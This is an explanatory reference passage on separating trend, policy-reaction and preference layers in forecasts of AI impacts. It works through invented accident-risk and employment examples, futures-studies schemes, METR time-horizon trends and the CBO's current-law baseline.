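# Separating trends, policy reactions and preferences in forecasts of AI impacts

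## Three claims inside one AI forecast

A forecast of AI impacts is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will do to jobs, security, research or another part of public life by a given date, often with a probability attached. Forecasters make these predictions by extending measured trends, surveying experts, running prediction markets and writing scenarios. Governments, companies and insurers use them to decide what to prepare for. A forecast nearly always depends on both where the technology is heading and how people will respond, and it may also partly reflect what the forecaster would like to happen. A careful forecaster can report these three parts separately.

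Three people who say "there is a 15% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030" may mean different things. The first may mean that the chance is 15% if companies keep building and governments keep regulating as they do today. The second may mean that the chance is 15% after accounting for the new laws, delayed releases and better safeguards they expect. The third may mainly be warning that the danger is intolerable and that somebody ought to act, and 10% or 20% would have served nearly as well.

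The *trend layer* of a forecast describes what follows if stated conditions, including policy, continue. AI systems may still improve quickly in this layer while laws and company safety practices stay as they are. The *reaction layer* covers how governments, developers and others will probably respond to events or to forecasts. The *preference layer* covers which outcomes someone wants and what they would give up for them. A *layered forecast* reports all three separately. Events can count against an estimate of a trend or a reaction, but they cannot refute a preference, such as a minister's willingness to delay a product by a year to make an accident less likely.

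Preferences can also enter through the choice of what to forecast, before anyone estimates anything. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant school in the study of existential risk defines its subject by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than by human extinction. They argue that this definition rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Whether or not one accepts their whole critique, the word "serious" also depends on a value judgement. If one forecaster counts any accident that kills at least ten people and another counts only those that kill at least a thousand, their percentages will differ even when they expect the same events. Writing the threshold down lets readers see the value judgement, although it does not remove it.

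### Projections, predictions, scenarios and recommendations

Climate researchers met this problem early, because the warming they try to estimate depends on policies that their own estimates may influence. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a projection as a possible future course of some quantity, often computed with a model. Projections, unlike predictions, are conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone labels it "most likely". A careless headline can therefore turn a projection into a forecast without changing any figures.

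A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop. The IPCC says that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. They are useful for showing what would follow from a set of assumptions. A recommendation is a claim about what someone should do. It combines a preference with a belief about what an action would achieve, and it doesn't imply that anyone will take the advice.

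Usage outside climate science is less settled. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), for instance, ties the word "forecast" to data and statistical models and uses "prediction" in its dictionary sense of foretelling. For separating layers, the treatment of reactions matters more than the method. A prediction includes the reactions the forecaster expects, each weighted by its probability, while a projection includes only those the forecaster assumes.

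The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has published all four kinds of statement within about a year and a half. *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025, describes AI systems that speed up their own development and reach superintelligence, a level far above human ability, late in 2027. Many readers took the year in the title for the group's prediction. When the group lengthened its estimates at the end of 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and that his prediction was now around 2030 (quoted in The Independent). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a specialist review for the research organisation RAND, shows the same confusion when it describes Kokotajlo as having moved from about 2027 to about 2030, although by his own account he started from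 a later date.

In July 2026, the group recommended that the major powers agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group does not expect this to happen merely because it proposed it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The 2027 date belongs to a scenario, 2030 to a prediction and 2040 to a recommendation, so reading them as successive predictions would wrongly suggest that the group was confused.

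The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concerns milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update acknowledges that the group had not made clear whether its dates were for the actual world or for a world in which nothing, such as government intervention, slows development. The group's supplementary materials implied that it had adjusted the dates for such slowdowns, but its members had not thought much about the matter, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. The group now makes its forecasts conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

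That forecast isolates the trend, which is a considerable improvement. But a ministry that wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually arrive has to add its own estimate of how governments and companies will behave, and the resulting date will probably be later than the published one. "As fast as is technically feasible" also differs from "under present policy", because present policy may already be slowing development.

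### How 15% comes apart

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that the risk of a serious AI accident by 2030 is 30% if nobody responds to the growing danger, and 5% if governments and developers do respond. Suppose also that a response has a 60% chance of happening, which leaves a 40% chance that it does not. The *unconditional forecast*, meaning the probability of the accident with every possible reaction already averaged in, weights each risk by the chance of the situation it belongs to:

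0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 12% + 3% = 15%

The 30% belongs to the trend layer and the 60% to the reaction layer. The 5% belongs to both, because it depends on how dangerous the technology is and how well the response works. None of these figures measures how bad an accident would be or what would be worth giving up to avoid one, so none belongs to the preference layer.

A reader can't tell from "15%" alone how likely the forecaster thinks a response is, or how great they think the risk would be with and without one. Forecasters A and B in the table below both give 15% but disagree on all three estimates. B thinks the risk is twice as high as A does, both with and without a response, but is much more confident that a response will come. C agrees with A about the risk in both cases but doubts that governments and developers will act.

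| Forecaster | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | Chance of a response | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 60% | 15% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 90% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 20% | 25% |

If the three discussed their headline numbers, A and B would think they agreed and would never discover that they disagree about the technology. Both would try to persuade C that AI is safer than C believes, which would be wasted effort for A, since A and C differ only about politics.

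The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that published estimates of AI risk differ widely partly because people silently assume different responses. Some expect companies to invest heavily in safety or governments to regulate strictly, and others do not. The essay gives no data for this conjecture, but a fairly easy test would be to ask the same people for all three numbers and see how much of the gap remains. It also cites Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far societies adapt to a threat. Someone with this bias underestimates the chance of a response or its effect, so their total is too high even if their view of the trend is sound.

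The components also matter when a forecaster revises the total. Suppose A lowers it from 15% to 10%. Governments may have passed laws that raise the chance of an adequate response from 60% to 80%, which gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Or new research may have shown that the risk without an adequate response was only 17.5% all along, which gives the same total with the chance of a response still at 60%. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, draws this distinction for climate change. Human action has lowered the risk by keeping emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas better evidence about how strongly temperature responds to emissions has lowered only the estimate. It might be reasonable to relax a little when better evidence lowers the estimate, but relaxing the effort that lowered the risk would bring the danger back.

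### Who needs which number

A planner who is choosing a policy needs both the 30% risk without the response and the 5% risk with it. Suppose the planner's own government would have to organise the response, at a cost of $15 billion, and an accident would do $100 billion of damage (again, invented figures). The response cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, so it saves $25 billion on average and is worth its cost. A planner who is given the 15% instead of the 30% may mistake it for the risk of doing nothing. The response then seems to cut the risk from 15% to 5%, a saving of only $10 billion, and the planner rejects it. This counts the response twice, because the 15% already includes a 60% chance that the planner approves it.

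Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general. They write that a decision-maker who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance, and they count this among the reasons officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the projected timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. The advice is sound, but the answers can mislead when governments respond mainly to situations that are already dangerous, because the risk observed alongside a policy then differs from the risk the policy causes. The example here assumes that this problem does not arise.

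An insurer needs the 15%, because it cannot bring about a response and a policy sold today must cover accidents whether or not governments act. If the policy pays $10 million if there is an accident, the average payout is $1.5 million, and the insurer adds its costs and profit to that. Pricing from the 30% would drive customers to a competitor, and pricing from the 5% would lose money over many such policies. A sensible insurer still keeps the components on file, because if it becomes clear in 2028 that no response is coming, the right price for new cover moves towards the price based on the 30%. An insurer that had stored only the total would have to redo its estimate from scratch.

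The planner needs preferences as well as probabilities, because two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. If the official favours the $15 billion response and the investor opposes it, they may still agree on the 30% and the 5% but put different values on what an accident would destroy and what a delay would forgo. Recording those values in the preference layer keeps them from arguing about percentages they agree on.

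### When the forecast itself causes a reaction

Publishing a *self-defeating forecast* makes the predicted outcome less likely, while publishing a *self-fulfilling forecast* makes it more likely. Many forecasts are neither. In an example from the essay on self-defeating predictions, the footballer Mohamed Salah does not stop trying to score just because people expect Liverpool to win. Forecasts of disaster are more likely to be self-defeating, because their readers can often prevent the disaster. A self-fulfilling effect helped shape the computer industry. According to Sarma and colleagues, Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a shared target that firms feared falling behind.

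In the running example, suppose that publishing the forecast alarms governments enough to raise the chance of a response from 60% to 80%. The total falls to 10%, so the published 15% is out of date as soon as people have read it. The 30% doesn't change, because it covers only what happens without a response. There is a fairly encouraging mathematical answer to whether a forecaster can find a total that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

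### The order of work

A layered forecast starts with a scheme that defines the layers and who fills in each. The next step is the *baseline*, a projection made under a stated assumption about policy, because forecasting a departure from present policy requires stating what that policy is. The forecaster then estimates how governments and developers will react, and uses conditional questions to estimate how much each reaction would change the outcome. Before publishing, the forecaster checks whether publication would itself change the numbers. The client's preferences are recorded separately so that they cannot influence the probabilities unnoticed. Scoring comes last and depends on all the earlier records. If governments do respond and 2030 passes without a serious accident, that result counts in favour of the 5% and the 60% but does not test the 30%.

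## Choosing a layered scheme from futures studies

A forecaster first has to decide which parts of a forecast to keep separate. Futures studies, the academic field that tries to think methodically about what may happen, has produced schemes for this since the 1960s. None of them divides a forecast into exactly trend, reactions and preferences, and futurists have never agreed on a single scheme, so it helps to know what each one separates and what it combines before borrowing it.

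### De Jouvenel on social and political change

The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel ran Futuribles, an international project that gathered expert speculation about possible futures and had published 83 essays by the mid-1960s. In *Futuribles* (1965), a paper about the project, he argued that there can be no science of the future, but that there are rigorous ways to think about it. His *Political Science and Prevision* (1965) applies this view to politics. It starts from the fact that people can affect only the future, so anyone making a decision already relies on some picture of it.

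The French version of the paper, *Science politique et tâches de prévision*, contrasts social change with political change. A social phenomenon is the sum of many individual decisions, so a rare attitude has little effect. The Amish of Pennsylvania refuse to own cars, but a forecaster of American car sales can ignore them. Knowing that Jean and Marie often quarrel doesn't help anyone estimate next year's divorces. In politics, however, high office magnifies the effect of the holder's traits. Violent antisemitism may be uncommon in a country and still determine its future if the head of government is a violent antisemite.

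De Jouvenel's best example comes from January 1762, when Frederick the Great of Prussia wrote that he would certainly go under if his bad luck continued. Empress Elizabeth of Russia had already died, and her nephew and successor Peter III, a fanatical admirer of Frederick, recalled the Russian troops. Peter reigned only briefly, but long enough to reverse the situation. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the course of the war.

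Political change also tends to come in jumps. De Jouvenel imagines that the share of people who never drink alcohol grows from a small minority to a majority. As a social trend, this growth can continue smoothly to any level. But if the abstainers become militant, they will ban alcohol for everyone once they have a majority, and the gradual change will end in an abrupt one. He concludes that methods for forecasting continuous social change, in which individual peculiarities cancel out, do not suit politics.

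This is a good reason to give the trend and the reactions separate entries, since they rest on different evidence. Past hiring figures are decent evidence of what millions of employers will do next year, but poor evidence of what one labour minister will do. De Jouvenel may overstate the role of personality, although he admits that a leader is always in a dangerous position and can choose only how to handle it. Many official reactions are fairly routine, such as paying more unemployment benefits during a recession.

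The boundary between "social" and "political" quantities is also hard to apply to AI. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, so a chief executive who delays a release can change a technological trend, much as a tsar could end a military campaign. A forecaster should ask how many independent decisions a quantity depends on and whether any one of them could change it substantially, rather than whether it is "social" or "political".

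The separate entries must eventually be considered together. De Jouvenel recalls Heinrich Brüning, who became German chancellor in March 1930 and treated the budget deficit as the country's main problem. His emergency decrees cut spending and raised taxes. Unemployment rose from three million to six million in two years. The Nazis, who had 12 seats in the Reichstag when he took office, won 107 in September 1930 and 230 in July 1932. De Jouvenel imagines a political scientist, ignorant of public finance, who warns Brüning in April 1930 that neglecting unemployment will put the country in grave political danger. A budget projection would not include that warning. De Jouvenel tells the story with hindsight, and it doesn't prove that a different budget would have stopped the Nazis, but he testifies that people could see the mistake at the time.

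His remedy was a forum where specialists would compare their expectations. Suppose economists foresee that costs will have to rise more slowly. Some want to slow the whole economy and accept unemployment, while others want the government to restrain incomes. A political scientist fears the political effects of unemployment, doubts that an incomes policy is feasible, and asks whether a flexible exchange rate would do instead. The forecast of political reactions has changed the question the economists must answer.

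### Where technology leads and where people want to go

Erich Jantsch's *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a 1967 study for the OECD, distinguishes exploratory from normative forecasting. Exploratory forecasting works forward from what people know today to what technology may become. Normative forecasting works back from a future goal or need to what would have to happen first. An exploratory study of AI might extrapolate the trend in AI capabilities to estimate which junior office tasks AI could take over by 2030. A normative study might start from a target for youth employment in 2030 and work back to the number of trainee posts employers would have to offer by 2028.

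The word "normative" can mislead, because a normative forecast begins with a preferred goal but doesn't predict that anyone will pursue it. The forecast becomes a recommendation only when someone argues that the goal is worth what it would take to reach. In exploratory forecasting, which works forward from the present, a forecaster can mix the technology's progress with governments' behaviour without noticing.

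In 1981 Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future in California, proposed dividing futures into possible, probable and preferable ones. Finding possible futures takes imagination, judging which are probable takes analysis, and deciding which are preferable takes values. Amara and Salancik say in *Forecasting* that a scientist sets out to test a model of the world, whereas a futures researcher wants a model good enough to permit choices. Including values fits that purpose, because someone making a choice has to know what they want as well as what is likely.

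Amara's division isolates the preference layer better than Jantsch's does, but a forecaster who calls a future "preferable" needs to say which person or group prefers it. Forecasters also have to distinguish their own preferences from those of the people whose behaviour they are forecasting. De Jouvenel gives the example of an economist who dislikes cars but whose forecast must still take account of the fact that people want them. In a layered forecast, the public's desire for cars is evidence about what will happen, and the economist's distaste should not affect the probabilities.

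The "probable" category works less well. An expert can call a fall in youth employment probable without saying what they expect governments to do, so the reader can't tell what policy response the forecast assumes. The bare 15% in the accident example has the same problem.

### The futures cone

Joseph Voros, an Australian scholar of foresight, arranged a longer list of futures in a cone that widens with time. *Improving the link between the futures field and policymaking* (Van Dorsser, Walker and colleagues, 2018) sets out his definitions. A possible future is one that we think can happen, perhaps using knowledge we don't yet have, such as how to build a warp drive. A plausible future could happen given our present understanding of how the world works. A probable future is likely given current trends. The projected future, at the centre of the cone, is the single default in which the past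 continues. Preferable futures are those someone thinks ought to happen, and they may lie anywhere in the cone.

The cone discourages people from treating a vivid story as a likely one. Van Dorsser and colleagues cite forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong's warning that anyone who uses scenarios to make forecasts is likely to be "both wrong and convincing".

The definition of the projected future causes more trouble because it covers the business-as-usual baseline, which can also count as the most probable future. This blurs the IPCC's distinction between projections and predictions. A forecaster who uses the cone should label the projected future with the policies it assumes.

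Van Dorsser and colleagues match the regions of the cone to four levels of uncertainty. At level 1, the projected future, a single estimate with a sensitivity test is adequate. At level 2, probable futures, analysts can list alternatives and say how likely each is. At level 3, they can list plausible futures but cannot judge their probabilities, and at level 4 they know only that they do not know. Preferable futures have no level because the scale measures how much analysts know about the future, not what people want from it.

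A model of policy analysis from the same authors is closer to a layered forecast than the cone is. It separates the outside forces that nobody in government controls, the system those forces act on, the policies, the outcomes, and the weights that different people give to the outcomes. Each part can have a different degree of uncertainty. A forecaster might be able to put probabilities on the progress of AI (level 2) but only list the ways parliament might respond (level 3). The weights can also be uncertain, for example when a ministry hasn't decided how much lost output it would accept to keep young people in work.

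### Prediction, exploration and targets

Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sort studies by the question that the user wants to answer. Predictive studies are about what will happen, explorative studies about what can happen, and normative studies about how to reach a specific target. Each kind has two forms:

- A predictive *forecast* assumes that the likely development unfolds, while a *what-if* study assumes that some specified event occurs.
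- An explorative *external* study concerns factors beyond the user's control, while a *strategic* study concerns what can happen if the user acts in a certain way.
- A normative *preserving* study looks for adjustments that would reach the target within the existing system, while a *transforming* study is for cases where the existing system blocks the necessary changes.

The what-if category is valuable because it makes the condition explicit. The division between external and strategic studies is also valuable because it makes users specify what they control. An insurer and a labour ministry might both ask how a wage subsidy would affect employment, but the subsidy is an external factor for the insurer and may be a strategic choice for the ministry.

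### Entry-level jobs in 2030, sorted twice

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know how many people under 25 will have office jobs in 2030. The table sorts six statements that might appear in the answer, first by this reference's layers and then by two of the schemes. The wage subsidy is an invented example.

| Statement | Layer | Futures cone | Börjeson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If firms keep adopting AI at today's pace and policy stays the same, junior employment will fall | Trend | Projected | What-if, or forecast if unchanged policy is also likely |
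| If the state pays half of trainees' wages from 2028, junior employment will fall less | Trend and reaction | Depends on how likely the subsidy is | What-if, or strategic if the ministry can decide |
| Parliament will probably approve the subsidy | Reaction | Probable | Forecast |
| Some students will read the forecast and choose other careers | Reaction | No separate place | No separate place |
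| Everyone who leaves education ought to be able to find a first job | Preference | Preferable | A possible target for a normative study |
| Keeping junior employment at today's level would take many more trainee posts | All three | No place for the route, only for the result | Preserving |

The cone would show the ministry which levels of employment are likely but not why. Junior employment might hold steady because AI is less useful than firms hoped, or because AI is extremely useful but a generous subsidy offsets the job losses. Both futures have the same employment figure and could have the same probability, so they could appear side by side in the cone. But the ministry could safely let the subsidy lapse only in the first case.

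The typology of Börjeson and colleagues handles that difference well, since the ministry can commission one what-if study with the subsidy and another without it. The two studies would give it the counterparts of the 30% and the 5% in the accident example, but not of the 60%, the chance of a response. The ministry could also ask for a forecast of what parliament will do, but the typology doesn't require one and would put it in the same category as forecasts of employment. The normative studies show how to reach a target but don't record who chose it or what they would give up for it.

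Neither scheme has a category for reactions to the forecast itself. A gloomy forecast might steer students towards nursing, or persuade employers that they can stop training juniors. French foresight at least partly addresses this. According to Futuribles' *Qu’est ce que la prospective ?*, contemporary approaches emphasise the perceptions and behaviour of actors, even though nobody can measure them. A forecaster who already has a list of actors can ask what each would do after reading the forecast.

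### Layers of interpretation

Some schemes use "layer" in a different sense. Inayatullah, in *Futures Studies*, explains causal layered analysis, a method for examining a problem at four depths. The *litany* is the everyday version of the problem, made up of headlines and commonly accepted data. The *systemic* causes lie below it, followed by the *worldview* that shapes what people take to be real, and then the *myth or metaphor* that supports the worldview.

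Inayatullah's example is the high rate of serious medical mistakes. At the litany level, the solution is more training for doctors. At the systemic level, it might be better communication or safer hospital design. At the worldview level, the problem is a hierarchy that ranks doctors above nurses and nurses above patients, so the solution is to give patients more power. At the myth level, he would replace "doctor knows best" with "take charge of your health". He considers each level true in its own terms and looks for solutions at all four.

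*A generalised “layered methodology” framework* (Voros, 2005) combines several such approaches into four strata, each of which may contain further layers. The strata run from short-term trends at the surface to long-term historical forces at the bottom. Practitioners can use the scheme as a template for their own.

These methods are for finding out how people understand a problem. They don't show which part of a probability depends on policy, and nobody can get the 30%, the 5% or the 60% by working through the levels from litany to myth. The worldview level also differs from the preference layer, since two officials may both believe that a first job is the proper way into adult life and still disagree about how much public money to spend on creating such jobs.

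Depth can still help a group decide what to forecast. In the employment example, the litany might be "AI is taking graduate jobs" and the underlying metaphor might be a ladder missing its bottom rung. A group that examined the metaphor might realise that it cares mainly about how young people acquire skills, and only secondarily about how many of them have office jobs. It would then want a forecast of skill acquisition, which an employment forecast would not provide, however carefully its layers were separated.

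### What policymakers can use

A logically tidy scheme can still produce reports that nobody uses. In *A Policy Sciences View of Future Studies* (1970), Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist at the Hebrew University and RAND, describes four barriers between futures work and policy: it may have no bearing on policy issues, lack credibility, be hard to use, or be unwelcome. Dror thought his colleagues wrongly assumed that good studies would reach policymakers by themselves. He offered fifteen guidelines, and several amount to instructions for layering.

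Dror wants forecasters to link each future to decisions that someone can take now. If they can find no link on an important subject, they should report that too, so that policymakers know to look for new ways of influencing the future or prepare to adapt. He also wants several alternatives, with explicit probabilities and assumptions, even when one future is very likely. This conflicts with the view of van Dorsser and colleagues that analysts sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all. Which advice to follow depends on the user. A ministry can sometimes find a policy that works tolerably well in every plausible case, and then it has little need for probabilities. An insurer has to set a price, which implies a probability even if none is stated.

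Dror calls it a categorical imperative to state assumptions and values openly. He also asks for "rigorous value-sensitivity testing", which in practice means checking whether a study's conclusion changes when someone with different values uses it. His moral reason is that value judgements belong to legitimate political decision-makers, not analysts. His practical reason is that policymakers often sense a hidden value judgement and become less willing to use the study, which he thinks is right. De Jouvenel gives another reason for openness in *The Art of Conjecture*. If the origins of rival predictions remain obscure, people can judge between them only after the event, which is too late for anyone who has to act beforehand.

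Dror comes closest to a reaction layer when he asks for separate study of political feasibility. He thinks it often matters more than technological or economic feasibility and is always harder to predict. But a forecaster also has to predict whether a feasible policy will be adopted, because a parliament that is able to pass a wage subsidy may not do so.

Dror also explains why a client may dislike the result. Clear alternatives force people to choose between competing values, which can endanger a coalition. Written expectations give outsiders a standard for judging what a government achieved, which makes it harder for the government to present whatever happened as its original goal. If Dror is right, a ministry may prefer a single vague number because no one can then hold it to the separate parts of the forecast. The forecaster should agree on the scheme with the client before there are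 any potentially embarrassing results.

### A rule for choosing

Choose the scheme according to what the client can change, and then add an entry for whatever the scheme omits.

A client who can only adapt to events, such as an insurer, can use the projected and probable regions of the cone, but the forecaster must add the policy assumption behind the projection and the chance of each important reaction. A client who can influence events should have paired what-if studies from the typology of Börjeson and colleagues, one with the client's action and one without, plus an estimate of what everyone else will do. If the client already has a target, a normative study will work, but the forecaster should record whose target it is and forecast separately whether anyone will follow the study's route to it. If the people involved can't agree on what the problem is, they should start with causal layered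 analysis and use one of the other schemes once they have a question. Any forecast that many people will read needs an entry for their reactions to it.

The forecaster can test the chosen scheme with three invented pieces of news: a new study finds that AI systems do less junior office work than people thought, parliament rejects the wage subsidy, and the client decides that it cares more about young people's wages than about how many of them have jobs. If the forecaster can't point to the entry that each piece of news changes, the scheme is too coarse.

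If the client is an insurer, the change in its priorities should not alter any probabilities. But if the client is a labour ministry, its new priorities may also affect which laws it proposes, so the forecaster should enter them twice, in the preference layer as what the ministry wants and in the reaction layer as evidence of what it will do.

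## Fixing the trend and its policy assumption

After choosing a scheme, the forecaster first fills in the trend layer. For someone else to be able to reproduce the trend, the forecaster must state the series of measurements, the period fitted, the functional form (the type of curve), the range around the central figure, and whatever is held fixed. "AI will soon do month-long projects if nothing changes" is too vague, because two competent people could derive different numbers from it. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face the kind of hostile scrutiny that climate models get, and outsiders can't provide that scrutiny if the forecaster omits any of these details.

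The choice of series matters most because it determines what is being forecast. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A labour ministry that extends a series on AI capabilities has not yet forecast how employers will use AI.

### METR's time horizons

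METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produces one of the most useful data series for forecasters, which tracks the time horizons of AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI system several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure step by step. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

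According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long it can work unattended. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a 16-hour horizon means roughly two days' work for a new contractor, though an experienced employee might need much less time.

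Forecasts depend heavily on the period to which the trend is fitted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reports a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and adds that growth may have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible doubling time of four months for 2024. A forecaster who fits the whole period will expect much slower progress than one who fits only the recent part of the same data. The long period contains more models, but some, such as GPT-2, are so unlike today's that METR would have to alter its test software considerably to rerun them. A forecaster who fits a short period may mistake a brief spurt for a trend.

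If H₀ is the horizon today and D is the doubling time in months, an exponential trend gives this horizon after t months:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. If the doubling time did fall from seven months to four, a single exponential doesn't describe the whole series, so the forecaster has to say which pace they expect to last.

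### Where the measurements stop

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because METR has too few long tasks. The tasks in its original set took people between one second and 16 hours, so results on them give little indication of whether a model's success rate would fall to 50% at 40 hours or at 60. METR can't make long tasks by combining short ones, because it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

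METR also revises its figures. When it moved to a larger set of tasks (Time Horizon 1.1), METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A trend entry should include the version of the test, the date of the figures, and a rule for what happens if METR replaces the test before the forecast comes due. Otherwise readers could mistake a change in the test for a change in AI.

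The tasks also come with clearer instructions than most paid work and are easier for a computer to score. METR found that AI systems do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole. In other fields it found similar exponential growth but different time horizons. A forecaster who needs a trend for a field such as office administration may therefore be able to use METR's doubling time, but shouldn't assume the same time horizon.

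### A pause or a slower trend

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is 16 hours today and doubles every four months. After a year it will have doubled three times, to 16 × 2³ = 128 hours. If governments impose a six-month pause during that year and progress stops completely while it lasts, only six months of growth remain, and the horizon reaches 16 × 2^(6/4), or about 45 hours. If there is no pause but the doubling time is seven months, the horizon reaches 16 × 2^(12/7), or about 52 hours.

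Someone who finds a horizon of around 50 hours at the end of the year can't tell whether a policy worked or the technology slowed down. Better measurement would not necessarily help, because both explanations can give exactly the same horizon. An eight-month doubling time without a pause also gives 16 × 2^(12/8), the same 45 hours. In practice the measurement would also be poor, because all these figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit.

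The path to the final figure is more informative:

| Case | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month doubling, no pause | 45 hours | 128 hours |
| Four-month doubling, pause in the first half of the year | 16 hours | 45 hours |
| Four-month doubling, pause in the second half of the year | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Seven-month doubling, no pause | 29 hours | 52 hours |

A flat stretch in the series suggests a pause but doesn't prove one. Companies release models at irregular intervals and METR doesn't test all of them, so the series may show no progress for half a year only because there was no suitable model to test. The forecaster should also record whether the pause covered training or only releases. If companies stopped releasing models but kept training them, a system with a 128-hour horizon could exist by December and enter the series as soon as METR could test it.

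The credit the pause deserves also differs between these cases. If the underlying doubling time had lengthened to seven months, the horizon would have been 52 hours without the pause and 29 with it, so the pause would have lowered it by a little over 23 hours. A minister who ordered the pause would then be overstating its effect if they claimed that it lowered the horizon from 128 hours to 45, a difference of 83.

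A forecaster can produce the gap between 128 and 52 hours without any policy, just by fitting the trend to 2024 instead of the whole period since 2019. A forecast range has to include both figures, and probably a faster trend too, because nothing rules out further acceleration. A three-month doubling time would give 256 hours. The range also widens quickly. After two years, the four-month trend gives 1,024 hours and the seven-month trend about 172, so the ratio between them grows from about 2.4 to about 6. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true figure today is 12 hours instead of 16, every later figure falls by a quarter.

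### Four meanings of "no policy change"

A forecaster who writes "128 hours if policy doesn't change" still has to explain what "policy doesn't change" means. It may mean that laws apply as written, including any parts that take effect later, and that legislators pass nothing new. It may mean that officials and companies continue their present practice, so an unenforced rule has no effect and a voluntary safety test counts. Some people use it to mean that governments carry out their announced plans. Others mean that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is the condition the AI Futures Project now attaches to its dates. AI Impacts uses a looser condition when it asks survey respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.

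These meanings can give very different numbers. Suppose a new law requires three months of safety testing before a company may release an AI system. The regulator is short of staff and clears systems after one month. The government has announced that it will extend the testing to six months. The horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and each month of testing sets released systems back by a month of progress.

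| Meaning of "no policy change" | Delay | Horizon of released systems after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laws as written | 3 months | 76 hours |
| Policies as practised | 1 month | 108 hours |
| Announced plans carried out | 6 months | 45 hours |
| As fast as technically feasible | None | 128 hours |

The technology is the same in every row. Only the last figure is useful to an engineer who wants to know what the technology could do, but it assumes that a law is repealed, so "no change" is an odd label for it. An insurer would probably start from the 108 hours and then ask how likely the regulator is to hire more staff.

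### The law as it stands

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects revenue and spending for the next ten years on the assumption that current tax and spending laws generally remain in place. Congress uses this baseline as a benchmark for new bills, so CBO doesn't try to guess what Congress will do. If CBO included a tax cut in the baseline because it was certain the cut would pass, the bill would appear to cost nothing. The planner who measured the response against the 15% made a similar mistake.

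CBO (2026) traces the specific rules mainly to the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. The word "generally" is necessary because Congress votes on part of the budget each year. Under a literal reading of the law, that spending would end when the current appropriations ran out, so the baseline needs a rule about renewing them. The rule is open to dispute, and a bill introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8569* (2026), proposes a baseline that assumes current levels of this spending continue.

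CBO also gives its cut-off dates. The baseline in CBO (2026) reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025, economic developments as of 3 December and, for the budget projections, laws in place on 14 January. CBO released it on 11 February (Swagel, 2026), when its trade assumptions were nearly twelve weeks old. AI forecasts need similar dates, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether a new regulation is already in the trend.

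A current-law baseline holds the law fixed but lets behaviour change, so it includes the ordinary reactions of existing institutions. CBO, for example, expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth. It also expects the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cut its main interest rate in 2026 because of risks to the labour market. The forecaster should list such reactions in the trend layer and leave them out of the reaction layer to avoid counting them twice.

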